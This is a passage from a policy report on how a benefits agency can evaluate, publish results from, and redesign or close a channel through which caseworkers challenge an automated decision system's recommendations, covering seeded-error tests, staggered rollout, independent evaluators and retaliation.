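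Five small offices can support only a rough estimate. Detecting a difference between 40% and 60% with 80% power requires about 97 seeded errors in each group, while detecting a difference between 40% and 50% requires nearly 390. These figures also assume that every file is independent. One excellent supervisor could raise a whole office's results, and with so few offices the random order may not even out such differences.

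Staggering also misses the main benefit of system-level dissent. If a caseworker in the first office reports the arrears fault and the supplier corrects it, applicants in all five offices benefit at once. The comparison would show no difference between offices, even though the channel had prevented hundreds of wrong recommendations. The evaluator has to count these corrections separately, by the number of people each fault affected.

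A staggered rollout also raises an ethical problem, because staff in the last office wait a year for protection that their colleagues already have. The agency could instead ban retaliation everywhere from the first day and stagger only the new form, the training and the second reviewers. This is probably worth doing, even though the agency would learn less about what protection achieves by itself.

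### Who evaluates, and what to publish

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and practical tests, which take a lot of resources. A checklist can confirm that the agency has a form, a named recipient and a rule against retaliation, but an agency could have all three and still have only what Kasneci and Kasneci call "fictional human oversight".

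At the invented agency, the seeded test and the double review together take about 1,600 hours a year, the work of one full-time employee. A smaller organisation could alternate the two checks or share an evaluator with other organisations.

Neither the operations manager nor the head of the channel should run the evaluation, because both have a reason to report success. According to POGO, the manager who runs the NRC's differing professional opinion process also evaluates it. An audit office or a university could evaluate the channel instead, provided it can search the system's logs, choose the seeded errors and publish without the agency's approval. An outsider may misunderstand benefit rules, so experienced caseworkers from another agency should check the seeded files.

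A study for the NRC, cited by POGO, lists transparent evaluation among the conditions for a good dissent process. POGO suspects that agencies overlook this condition more often than the others. The State Department doesn't publish the number or content of the messages it receives. The NRC has been much more open, and outsiders know about its problems because it published its surveys. An agency that publishes honest figures can therefore look worse than one that publishes nothing, and legislators should keep this in mind when they compare the two.

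The annual report should give each of the six measures with its margin of error and the number of cases it is based on. A Department of Labor example report for a fictional state is a useful model. It lists 128 completed reviews from 24,304 denials, gives an improper denial rate of 11.55%, plus or minus 5.95 percentage points, and notes the weeks when the state failed to draw a sample. The benefits agency should also publish the number of unanswered dissents and the outcome of every retaliation complaint. It should leave out results for groups so small that colleagues could identify someone, and it should keep the current seeded errors secret.

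### When to redesign or close the channel

The agency should decide which results will require action before it sees them. Otherwise, a manager can dismiss that year's figures as unusual.

| Result | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low sensitivity | Staff cannot see the errors | Show them the figures the system used, and allow more time per case |
| Reasonable sensitivity, high criterion | Staff see errors but keep quiet | Strengthen protection, shorten the form and look for hidden targets |
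| Many false alarms and a growing backlog | Staff challenge on weak evidence | Clarify the rules and tell staff why challenges failed |
| Good detection of seeded errors, poor detection in double review | Staff miss unfamiliar errors | Investigate the missed cases as a system-level dissent |
| Fast answers that an outsider finds wrong | Panels lack time or evidence | Extend deadlines and improve access to the logs |
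| Confirmed retaliation | Protection has failed | Reverse the decision, discipline the manager and offer dissenters an intermediary |

The agency should act on a result only if it is larger than its margin of error. For example, a drop in detection from 40% to 36% in a test of 200 files may be due to chance. The exception is confirmed retaliation, where one case is enough to act on.

Low use alone never justifies closing a channel. Harm would be a better reason. Gaube and colleagues set a demanding standard, that people and an AI system together do better than either would alone. If overrides of one type of case still introduce more errors than they correct after two attempts at redesign, the agency should stop accepting them for that type. It should keep the system-level route open, because caseworkers who judge single cases poorly may still notice that the software has changed.

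A channel that exposes people to retaliation is also harmful, and some federal employees told POGO that they see their own channel as a trap for the disloyal. If the agency cannot protect people who sign their dissents, it should stop inviting signed dissents and send dissent through an outside intermediary until it can.

Poor results may also be a reason to suspend the automated system. Suppose the double review finds that 12% of refusals are wrong and the seeded tests show that staff catch few of them. The agency should put the affected cases on hold and keep the channel open while caseworkers decide them by hand. Closing the channel would save some money but leave the wrong refusals in place.
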